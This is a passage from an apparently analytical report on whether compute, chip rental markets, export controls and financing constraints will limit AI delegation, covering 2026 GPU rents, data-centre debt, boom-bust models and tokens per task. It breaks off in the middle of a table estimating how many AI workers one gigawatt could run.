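In Epoch AI's example, two developers start with a 20 per cent share of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. The next table extends the example to all five developers, assuming they start with 45 per cent, and to slower growth in the world's supply. The developers' compute quadruples every year in all cases.

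| Developers | Room left if world compute triples each year | Room left if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Two, starting at 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Five, starting at 45% | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |

Counting from the end of 2025, the available chip capacity would be used up by autumn 2027 in the tightest case. It would run out sooner than that, because Meta will probably keep using some of its chips for advertising.

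After that, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That looks impossible unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Growth of 2.5-fold or threefold a year instead of fourfold is a lasting slowdown as this report defines it, although compute would still be growing rapidly.

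Like a local power shortage, this slowdown would hold back new models more than delegation, because delegated work can run on anybody's chips. When Anthropic outbids a company that runs a downloaded model for its customers, some of those customers' delegated work moves to Anthropic, and the total amount of delegated work may not change much. But when Anthropic outbids a company that uses chips for advertising, chips that were used to rank posts are used to write code instead, and the world's capacity for delegation grows faster than its compute. That extra growth ends when there are few such chips left to take.

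### The 2026 rental market

Companies that own AI chips often rent them out by the hour. Fabs take years to respond to a shortage, but rents can respond in days, so the rental market is the best place to observe the balancing loop.

Rents for H100 chips fell for two years before they rose. SemiAnalysis' H100 index dropped from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One-year contracts reached their low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 they cost $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips for immediate use had sold out. The index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 that winter, so customers who wanted a chip immediately faced a wait rather than a higher price.

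The rise continued with newer chips. *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site TechNews, reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 reached a record $6.11 on 30 May and then fell, and that traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would reach a new high. Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20 per cent in July, according to the newsletter ARPU. By 28 November the B200's rental price had passed its May record and stood at $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

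Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause of the rise in the first half of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. In the same June newsletter, two Epoch AI researchers informally estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing three- or fourfold.

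Ornn, which tracks actual rental deals, recorded a peak in rents for the B300 chip in mid-October and for the B200 and the older H200 in early November. By the last week of November, rents had fallen by 24 per cent for the B300, 9 per cent for the B200 and 16 per cent for the H200, according to Parekh.

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw signs of a broader cooldown. Its main evidence came from SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres. 钛媒体, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* that SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. It also reported that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate. Days later, The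 Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

There were several causes. The US government had just barred Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which freed those chips for other customers. Parekh adds that SpaceX mostly rents on short leases and wants to find tenants before a wave of new Nvidia chips arrives in 2027. Some buyers had also ordered too much, as buyers often do in a long shortage. Brokers told the technology news site The Information that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

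This was much more likely a turn in a cycle than the end of scarcity. Renting a B200 still cost $8.92 in early December, 40 per cent more than three months before, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. At current rents an owner could recover the price of a chip in about nine months, and chips last for years. Returns that high would not last if chips were plentiful. The 50,000 chips Anthropic gave up were also only about 5 per cent of what it had at the end of 2025, and a much smaller share of what it has now.

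The fall in prices was also uneven. Elon Musk wrote on 28 November that clusters of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper but that some large, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, prices for the B200, H100 and H200 rose that week and only the B300's fell, so this doesn't look like a collapse in prices.

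A real glut could come in 2027. Shipments are due to rise by another 43 per cent, and 中财网 reports concern that data centres won't be able to install all the chips. Rents might then fall even while demand was still growing, because chips earn nothing without a powered building and their owners may stop ordering. The June dip is a reason to be cautious about any forecast based on a few weeks of prices.

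In 2026, the chip shortage hardly showed in the prices AI users paid. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose by 48 per cent while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Better hardware and software also helped, since a chip that produces many times more tokens can be worth a much higher rent even when each token sells for less.

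Scarce compute therefore wasn't limiting delegation in autumn 2026, because it had not made AI work more expensive for users. AI companies absorbed the higher rents, and use kept surging. The rents strained the companies' own budgets, and Anthropic's lapsed lease may be an early sign of this. Phillips also reports that customers' spending on AI has slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users, so developers may not be able to keep subsidising their customers for long. If they stop, the cost of scarce chips could start to limit delegation just as chips become easier to get.

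### China as a test of scarcity

Export controls have created something close to a natural experiment, in which China gets far fewer chips than the United States for reasons other than lack of demand. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes chips it makes itself.

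The United States restricts exports of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the equipment restrictions may matter more in the long run. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, blames them for Huawei's failure to make AI chips at scale. Memory is Huawei's tightest bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's lead should shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to nine times in compute per gigabyte. Together, these figures give Nvidia about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. More Chinese memory would therefore help less than expected, because Huawei's processors would then be the constraint.

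Huawei's Horinger data centre illustrates these limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 1,180 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's figures. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, growing by less than 60 per cent a year. The world's compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, so China will fall further behind if Horinger is typical.

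Peak speed probably overstates the practical performance of Chinese chips as well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

Yet Chinese models are only a few months behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, slightly more than in October 2025. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap is a rough measure of China's lag.

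A four-month lag is surprisingly short. America has about seven times as much compute as China, and compute that grows 2.5-fold a year takes just over two years to grow sevenfold. If capability depended only on national compute, Chinese models would be about two years behind.

Part of the explanation is that national totals are a poor guide to how much compute one developer has. American compute is spread over many companies and uses, so a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model can get closer to its American rivals than the totals suggest. But Chinese developers have also had help from abroad, which makes their progress a less reliable test of how much a chip shortage limits developers.

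Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer copy some of the results of an expensive training run without paying for it. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the four-month figure depends on distillation. Published research has a similar effect, since a method that took an American laboratory hundreds of experiments to find may take a Chinese one only a few to reproduce.

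Smuggled chips probably matter less. Grunewald and Fist estimated that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024, a figure quoted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is a lot for one developer but small compared with China's 10 per cent share, which is roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American companies.

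Rented chips may be more important. Export rules long allowed Chinese companies, in general, to use Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing them, according to Epoch AI. National totals count those chips as Malaysia's. This route is now closing. Even before the new American rule, Nvidia had told its overseas cloud partners that 51 per cent of their customers must be non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Downing also reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s has surged to $2.8 million, so Chinese buyers are clearly short of chips.

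The loss of rented chips will make 2027 a better test of how much scarce compute holds Chinese developers back. If their models stay four months behind, compute matters less to a follower than most people assume. A slip to a year behind would mean that access to foreign chips had been offsetting the scarcity. Export policy could make the effect hard to measure again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

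Chinese developers can learn from models trained with abundant American compute, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen in a shortage that affected everyone. If TSMC's output stopped growing, the leading developers would slow too, and there would be no stronger model elsewhere to copy. New models could then be delayed by much more than four months.

China's lag in capability is also a poor guide to how much its people delegate, because delegation depends on inference capacity as well as on good models. With a seventh of America's compute and similar efficiency, China can run about a seventh as much AI work, for about four times as many people. The difference in what each country's own people can delegate is smaller than these figures suggest, because American data centres serve customers all over the world, but it is still likely to be much larger than a four-month gap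 in capability implies. A country short of chips can have AI good enough to take over a job but too little capacity to use it everywhere that job is done.

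## Can the build-out be financed?

AI companies can usually get more electricity and chips if they pay enough and wait, but first they have to find the money. Capital spending by the big cloud companies is on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. In May, Epoch AI estimated that total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. This spending took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out.

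### Who pays

Those profits still pay for most of the build-out. But according to *The economics of the AI boom*, the share that companies paid for with their own cash fell from about 100 per cent to about 60 per cent in three years.

Bonds are the simplest kind of outside money. Six companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, had sold about $244 billion in bonds by July 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024. These figures are from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

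A lot of the borrowing for data centres never appears on technology companies' balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "shadow borrowing". A separate company owns the data centre and borrows to build it, often from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly. The technology company takes a minority stake and rents the site.

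Schmedders (2026) reports in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that Meta owns 20 per cent of the venture behind its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. The venture borrowed roughly $27 billion, or about 90 per cent of the project's value. It has $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on its debt, so an 11 per cent fall in that cash would leave it short. Meta can leave the lease every four years, but must then make up the difference if the site sells for less than an agreed sum.

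Some lenders accept chips as security. If xAI defaults on a $5 billion loan from 2025, its lenders can take over the Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it out until they are repaid, according to McNulty (2026) in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) compares such loans to aircraft leasing in *Financing the AI Buildout*, but points out that chips become obsolete much sooner than aircraft.

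Nvidia finances some of its customers. It has offered a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, and OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. Nvidia also has agreements in principle with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026).

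Companies can also sell shares. Meta plans to raise $95 billion this way, as Jason Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not borrow on this scale by themselves. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that they rent computing from cloud companies with good ratings, and so in effect rely on those companies' creditworthiness.

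### Revenue, debt and doubt

In good times, revenue pays for capacity, and the capacity earns more revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and was close to $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in more cash than it spent, and its revenue was nearly 50 per cent higher than in the second, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). Revenue that grew 50 per cent every quarter would grow fivefold in a year, although Anthropic had grown even faster in the spring.

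Debt limits the build-out. As companies build more, they borrow more, and as their debts grow, lenders start to doubt that revenue will cover them. Lenders then charge higher interest or refuse to lend, so companies build less.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* has an equation for how far reinvestment can carry growth. Without its term for the cost of deploying AI, it is

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = rK^{\zeta} - \delta K$$

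Here $K$ is capital, $r$ sets how much companies reinvest, $\delta$ is the rate at which equipment loses value, and $\zeta$ describes how returns change with the amount of capital. Growth can keep accelerating if $\zeta$ is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows and eventually stops if it is below 1. With $\zeta = 0.8$, ten times as much capital brings in only 6.3 times as much money to reinvest but loses ten times as much value. A price war between AI companies lowers returns in this way, because each new chip earns less than the last.

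Unlike electricity and chip capacity, credit doesn't have to be built, so lenders can withdraw it within weeks if their expectations change and restore it almost as fast. A loss of confidence could therefore set off the spiral of growth and underinvestment even while customers were still waiting for capacity.

### How far can spending grow?

Epoch AI thinks that fourfold annual growth in compute would eventually require capital spending to at least double every year. Doubling would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, or 6 to 7 per cent of world output. Even that might not be enough, because chips give only about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. In the long run, spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about three, every year. At that rate it would reach $29 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of world output.

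The planned American data centres would take about 2.8 per cent of GDP a year until 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that American railway investment averaged 2.4 per cent of GDP during the railway boom of 1865 to 1890.

Suppose investors would put at most 3 per cent of world output into AI. Cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year, and at that rate total spending would reach the limit in a little over two years. After that it could grow only as fast as the economy. The compute that companies bought each year would then grow by roughly 35 per cent a year, almost all of it from better chips, and growth in the total stock would gradually fall to the same rate. That would be a lasting slowdown from today's 2.5-fold annual growth, because the limit would rule out spending more, which can ease a shortage of turbines or chip factories.

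### Why the interest rate matters less than the loan

A company that borrows $P$ at interest rate $i$ and repays it in equal instalments over $n$ years pays this much each year:

$$\text{Payment} = \frac{P\,i}{1-(1+i)^{-n}}$$

The table applies the formula to a site that costs $35 billion.

| Terms of the loan | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| Five years, no interest | $7.0 billion |
| Five years at 6% | $8.3 billion |
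| Five years at 10% | $9.2 billion |
| Five years at 15% | $10.4 billion |
| Three years at 6% | $13.1 billion |

Raising the interest rate on a five-year loan from 6 to 10 per cent adds only 11 per cent to the yearly payment, because most of the payment goes towards repaying the loan itself. If the lender wants the money back in three years, the yearly payment rises far more.

Expected revenue matters more than the interest rate. Suppose the site earns an invented figure of $12 billion a year after running costs. After loan payments, it makes $3.7 billion at 6 per cent interest and $2.8 billion at 10 per cent, so the company would build it in either case. If income were a third lower, at $8 billion, the site would lose money at both rates. Income only 8 per cent below forecast would reduce profit by about as much as the rise in interest from 6 to 10 per cent.

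Access to credit also matters more. If lenders put up 80 per cent of the cost, a company with $7 billion of its own can build a $35 billion site. If they put up only 60 per cent, the same $7 billion is enough to build half the site, and if they refuse to lend, it is enough for a fifth.

Lenders have reason to lend less against chips. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that chips lose value faster than companies repay the loans on them, and cites a fall of about 57 per cent in H100 rents over two years. A borrower who takes a five-year loan at 6 per cent for 80 per cent of a chip's price still owes 51 per cent of that price after two years. If the chip's resale value had fallen as far as the rent, it would be worth 43 per cent of the original price, and the lender could not recover the full balance by selling it. Rents rose again in 2026, so the same loan might have been safe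 a year later.

Expensive credit also affects which companies build. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes two companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips, one borrowing at 7 per cent and the other at 15. For a $35 billion site, the second would pay $1.9 billion a year more, so the first could undercut its prices. A general rise in interest rates would have little effect on AI users. If the site earned revenue at the ratio Huang gave, $40 billion a year for every $50 billion invested, the rise from 6 to 10 per cent would add about 3 per cent to their bills.

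### The credit strain of autumn 2026

In October the research firm Gartner estimated that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a reasonable return, but would get no more than $3.6 trillion. It also expects more than 80 per cent of neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, to lose their independence by 2030. Gartner is forecasting poor returns rather than weak demand, since $3.6 trillion over five years is about $720 billion a year, or 16 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Cheaper AI would widen the gap without reducing delegation, because the same work would bring in less revenue.

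CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, came under the most pressure. It plans to spend $35–39 billion on new capacity in 2026, while analysts expect revenue of nearly $13 billion, so it depends on outside money for most of what it builds. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that its shares fell by more than 15 per cent on 14 October and that the yield on one of its bonds passed 16 per cent. The cost of insuring its debt implied a nearly 63 per cent chance of default within five years. Such figures tend to overstate the risk, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for bearing it.

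CoreWeave's existing debt had not become more expensive. Rike and Buchanan put the interest on 96 per cent of it at 7 per cent, so the higher yields mainly affect what it can build next. But CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more while its customers sign for shorter periods, according to a New York Times report cited by Parekh. It would therefore still owe rent if those customers left.

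Debt with stronger backing also lost value. Hyperion's bonds fell from above face value in early July to about 92 cents on the dollar in October, according to Financial Times figures cited by 赵 in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售*. Bonds for a site in Georgia that Microsoft will rent fell below 88 cents. An investment chief at the insurer Allianz linked the fall partly to delays in power and construction, which lenders had taken too lightly.

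New money became harder to raise. AI-related borrowing worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is building data centres for OpenAI, put its stock market listing on hold, and the chip-rental company Firmus shelved its own. OpenAI cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Bloomberg reported that a large European bank was nearing its lending limit for the technology sector, and that the bond investor Pimco had sold about half its holdings in two big data centre deals. 金融界 reported that bankers were also finding it harder to pass the risk on to insurers.

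The Financial Times also cited a count of at least 47 large American projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or authorities blocked, during 2026. Credit was only one cause, since many lacked power or permits. But lenders are less likely to finance a site that may not get power.

The largest companies could still raise huge sums. By early November SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion and Microsoft $25 billion, together nearly three times the industry's total for September. Oracle planned to raise another $20 billion. Jason Ma reports that analysts at Bank of America still considered capital ample for borrowers with good credit ratings. But Meta said it wanted to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market".

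Nvidia's results in November also showed no shortage of buyers. Its quarterly profit rose from $59.7 billion to $64.9 billion, according to Technopolis News. But customers had arranged financing for many of those chips months earlier, so a credit squeeze would take time to show up in chip sales.

So far, lenders have become more selective about borrowers but have not left the industry. Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from other businesses. Musk's SpaceX competes with those companies, but the bond prices are consistent with his claim. Losing those companies would slow the build-out but not stop it, since even CoreWeave's planned spending is less than 5 per cent of the $800 billion that Jason Ma reports for a handful of large cloud companies.

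A cutback by one of the giants would be more serious. Schmedders points out that many investments that look separate depend on the same few customers. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta, it did the same for the debt of two data centre ventures that rely on Meta's rent. Lenders could lose confidence in several projects at once even if no company defaulted. Supplier finance could spread the damage further, because a fall in chip sales would leave Nvidia with less money to support other customers.

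### A model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model how investment alone can produce booms and busts. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI dries up, as in the late 1980s. They start with one product:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = bz - dx$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ry\left(1-\frac{y}{u}\right) - \alpha xy$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha xy - cz$$

Supply $x$ grows with investment $z$ and otherwise decays. Demand $y$ grows towards the size of the market, $u$, but falls as supply satisfies it. Investment grows with sales, $\alpha xy$, and declines without them. The other letters are constants.

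The outcome depends on $\alpha$, which measures how strongly supply meets demand and sales attract investment. With the paper's settings, supply dies out if $\alpha$ is below 0.001, and the market stabilizes if $\alpha$ is between 0.001 and about 0.005. Above that, the market goes through booms and busts forever, even without an outside shock, because investment made during the boom keeps adding supply after demand has fallen.

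Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies, each of which enlarges the market for its neighbours. If this effect is strong, busts appear even at $\alpha = 0.001$, a fifth of the threshold for a single product. The cycles become irregular and generally larger, until demand collapses to zero. Networks with a few dominant hubs become unstable sooner, which is worrying because the AI industry depends heavily on Nvidia and a few cloud companies.

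The numbers illustrate these patterns and are not fitted to AI. The equations include no debt or lenders. They also assume that meeting demand uses it up, which suits delegation poorly. A company that has handed its customer service to AI needs computing every day, so its demand would probably survive a crash in investment.

### What a crash would do to delegation

A crash would reduce new capacity, but most installed chips would keep running. At $60 per MWh, electricity for the $35 billion site costs less than $0.5 billion a year, compared with $8.3 billion a year in payments to its lenders. Even with staff and repair costs included, an owner who cannot pay the lenders usually does better by running the chips than by switching them off, as does anyone who takes over the site after a default.

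The change of owner could cause interruptions. Roughly 9 per cent of data centre chips fail each year. McNulty warns that a large cluster needs constant attention from people who know its quirks, and that they may leave when the company fails. CoreWeave's lenders have some protection, because Nvidia has promised to buy the company's unsold computing capacity until 2032.

The next table estimates how much compute the world would have after a crash, with compute at the time of the crash set at 100. It assumes that compute grew 2.5-fold in the year before the crash, that each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year, and that nobody repairs the 9 per cent of chips that fail.

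| Yearly spending on chips after the crash | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 174 | 266 | 381 |
| Half | 132 | 174 | 228 |
| One tenth | 99 | 101 | 106 |
| None | 91 | 83 | 75 |

If companies halved their spending and never raised it again, the world would still have more than twice today's compute after three years. Had compute kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached nearly 16 times today's level, so the cut would put the world about two years behind, and the gap would keep growing. Compute would stop growing only if spending fell by about 90 per cent.

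Half the money might also buy more than half as many chips, because chip makers could cut prices. Leaving chip factories idle is very expensive, and Nvidia is profitable enough to lower its prices considerably. A shortage of capital would then reduce chip makers' profits before it greatly reduced the number of chips.

Whether AI became cheaper for users would depend on the cause of the crash. If users wanted less AI than builders had expected, owners would compete for tenants and rents would fall. If lenders withdrew while demand stayed strong, fewer new chips would be available and rents could rise. AI developers that depend on investors might also have to stop selling below cost. In either case, delegation could continue on existing models, but developers would probably postpone expensive training runs.

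### The fibre-optic comparison

Optimists often point to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more cable than the internet could then use. Many of those companies failed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide undersea network, went bankrupt in 2002, but its cables kept carrying traffic. The glut made bandwidth cheap, which helped later companies offer online video and cloud computing. If AI followed the same course, a crash would ruin investors but still increase delegation in the long run.

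Chips lose their usefulness faster than fibre, which lasts for decades and can carry more data when the equipment at each end is upgraded. A chip's peak speed is fixed, and newer chips soon do the same work with less electricity. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, 62 per cent of chips would still work after five years and 39 per cent after ten, though many would no longer be worth running.

But chips may not need to last that long. A telecoms network running at a twentieth of its capacity takes more than four years to fill if traffic doubles every year. If half of all AI chips stood idle and demand grew 2.5-fold a year, all of them would be in use again in about nine months. If demand grew by only 20 per cent a year, this would take nearly four years, and many of the chips would be obsolete by then. A chip glut would therefore do little to support delegation unless demand was still growing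 quickly.

The buildings and power connections are more like fibre, because they would outlast several generations of chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.6 billion goes on the building and its power supply. Companies that bought such sites cheaply after a crash could skip the long wait for electricity and, once lenders returned, add computing power faster than builders can today.

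## How much work can AI do with a fixed amount of computing power?

If lenders withdrew and the build-out stopped, the world would have a nearly fixed stock of AI chips, but those chips could still do more work every year. The amount of work depends on two things:

$$\text{AI work done} = \text{inference compute} \times \text{work per unit of compute}$$

A company can get more work from AI by moving chips from training to inference, but it soon runs out of chips to move. If it already uses half its compute for inference, for example, moving the rest can at most double the work its AI does. So a limit on compute can hold delegation down for long only if the amount of work AI does per unit of inference compute grows slowly.

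### Getting more out of each chip

A language model answers in two stages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. They then generate the answer one token at a time, and for each token they must read the entire model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory.

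Reading the model from memory takes just under a millisecond whether the rack serves one user or several hundred, so operators serve many users with each reading. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack serving 100 users at once could in theory write about 109,000 tokens a second, and one serving 869 could write about 667,000. Beyond that, calculation becomes the constraint, and adding users only slows everyone down. Where memory is still the constraint, a small model can also predict the next few tokens for the large one to check together, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Real racks produce less than the theory predicts, and Epoch AI cut its figure for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000 after comparing its estimates with 111 test runs.

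Adding users to a full rack doesn't make it more efficient, but engineers keep finding other savings, and AI now helps them. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote some of the software that runs it and helped cut the cost of serving it by 20 per cent. If compute use fell as much as cost, the same chips could do 25 per cent more work.

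Newer chips bring a further gain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run 77 per cent more agents than a year earlier. This gain comes from new hardware, so it would stop if the world stopped making chips.

A world short of electricity but not of chips could gain much more by replacing old chips with new ones. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, replays recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Wccftech, a hardware news site, gives the results as 61,400 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's GB300 and 2,600 for its older H200, a 24-fold difference. Nvidia puts the gain at up to 20-fold. Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300 test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself, so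 better tuning may account for part of the gap.

### What falling prices show

These figures leave out the largest source of progress, which is that small new models can do what only large ones could do before. This progress is reflected in the price of a given level of ability, which Epoch AI finds has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that a model as capable as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years, or about 32 times cheaper each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its small Luna model matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall.

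Falling prices overstate the saving in compute because they also reflect competition and cheaper hardware. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence, probably in large part because of profit margins. Prices can also rise, and Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Chips delivered 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year from 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Dividing OpenAI's 17-fold price fall by that improvement leaves a factor of about 11 for better software and thinner margins combined.

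*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, after limiting the comparison to open models, where competition keeps margins thin, and removing the effect of falling hardware prices. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do 100 times as much work of the same quality after 4.2 years.

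Users can also get more work from the same computing power immediately by choosing a weaker model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Ember 36 points on its intelligence index, against 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder. Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. If the computing power per task differs by the same ratio, a company short of chips could do about fifty times as many tasks by using the weaker model, which would be good enough for many of them. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the best available, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

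So far, though, users have mostly responded to falling prices by moving to better models. The average price they paid per token therefore stayed roughly constant through 2025, even as each level of ability became far cheaper. Much of the gain in efficiency has gone into harder tasks and better answers, so it has increased the number of tasks by less than the fall in prices suggests.

### Longer tasks use more tokens

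Agents also use many more tokens than chatbots. A typical request on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, which draws on coding sessions that users agreed to share, gives medians of 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. A task can also take many requests, usually 20 to 100 according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a conference talk.

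AI chips write fewer tokens per second when prompts are long. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if every prompt had 8,000 tokens, 6 billion if every prompt had 25,000, and only 500 million if every prompt had 128,000. This 40-fold drop overstates the slowdown for agents, because Epoch AI treats each request as new, while an agent's next request mostly repeats what came before. In SemiAnalysis' example session, the chips retrieve 93 per cent of the input from storage and process only the rest. But the stored text takes up scarce memory, as SemiAnalysis points out, so long sessions still reduce the number of agents a chip can serve.

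If better software triples the work each chip can do every year, but agents also use twice as many tokens per task each year, work per unit of compute grows by half annually. A fixed stock of chips then takes over 11 years to reach 100 times as many tasks, compared with 4.2 years if tokens per task stay constant. The doubling is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast tokens per task are growing across all uses. Some of the extra tokens also go to work that earlier models couldn't do, and developers have started to reduce token use. Willison reports that one of the two Gemini 4 models uses fewer tokens per turn than the other at the same price.

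### How many AI workers could one gigawatt run?

The slowest speed AgentPerf accepts is 20 tokens a second for each agent. If the figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt refers to that speed, which seems likely, the chips generate about 1.2 million tokens a second per megawatt, or 1.2 tokens per joule. A rough estimate of 1 token per joule is more realistic, because agents spend some time waiting for software tools and for the first token of each reply.

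The number of tokens needed to do a day of a person's work is much harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates from reports about technology companies that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens per day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The estimate below assumes that one of these amounts is enough to do everything a person does in eight hours, which none of these companies has shown.

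The number of AI workers is then

$$N = \frac{P \times a \times j \times u \times 86{,}400}{d}$$

where $P$ is one billion watts, $a$ is the share of power that reaches the chips, $j$ is output tokens per joule, $u$ is the average load on the chips, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and $d$ is output tokens per working day.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's power that reaches the chips | 40% | 50% | 60% |
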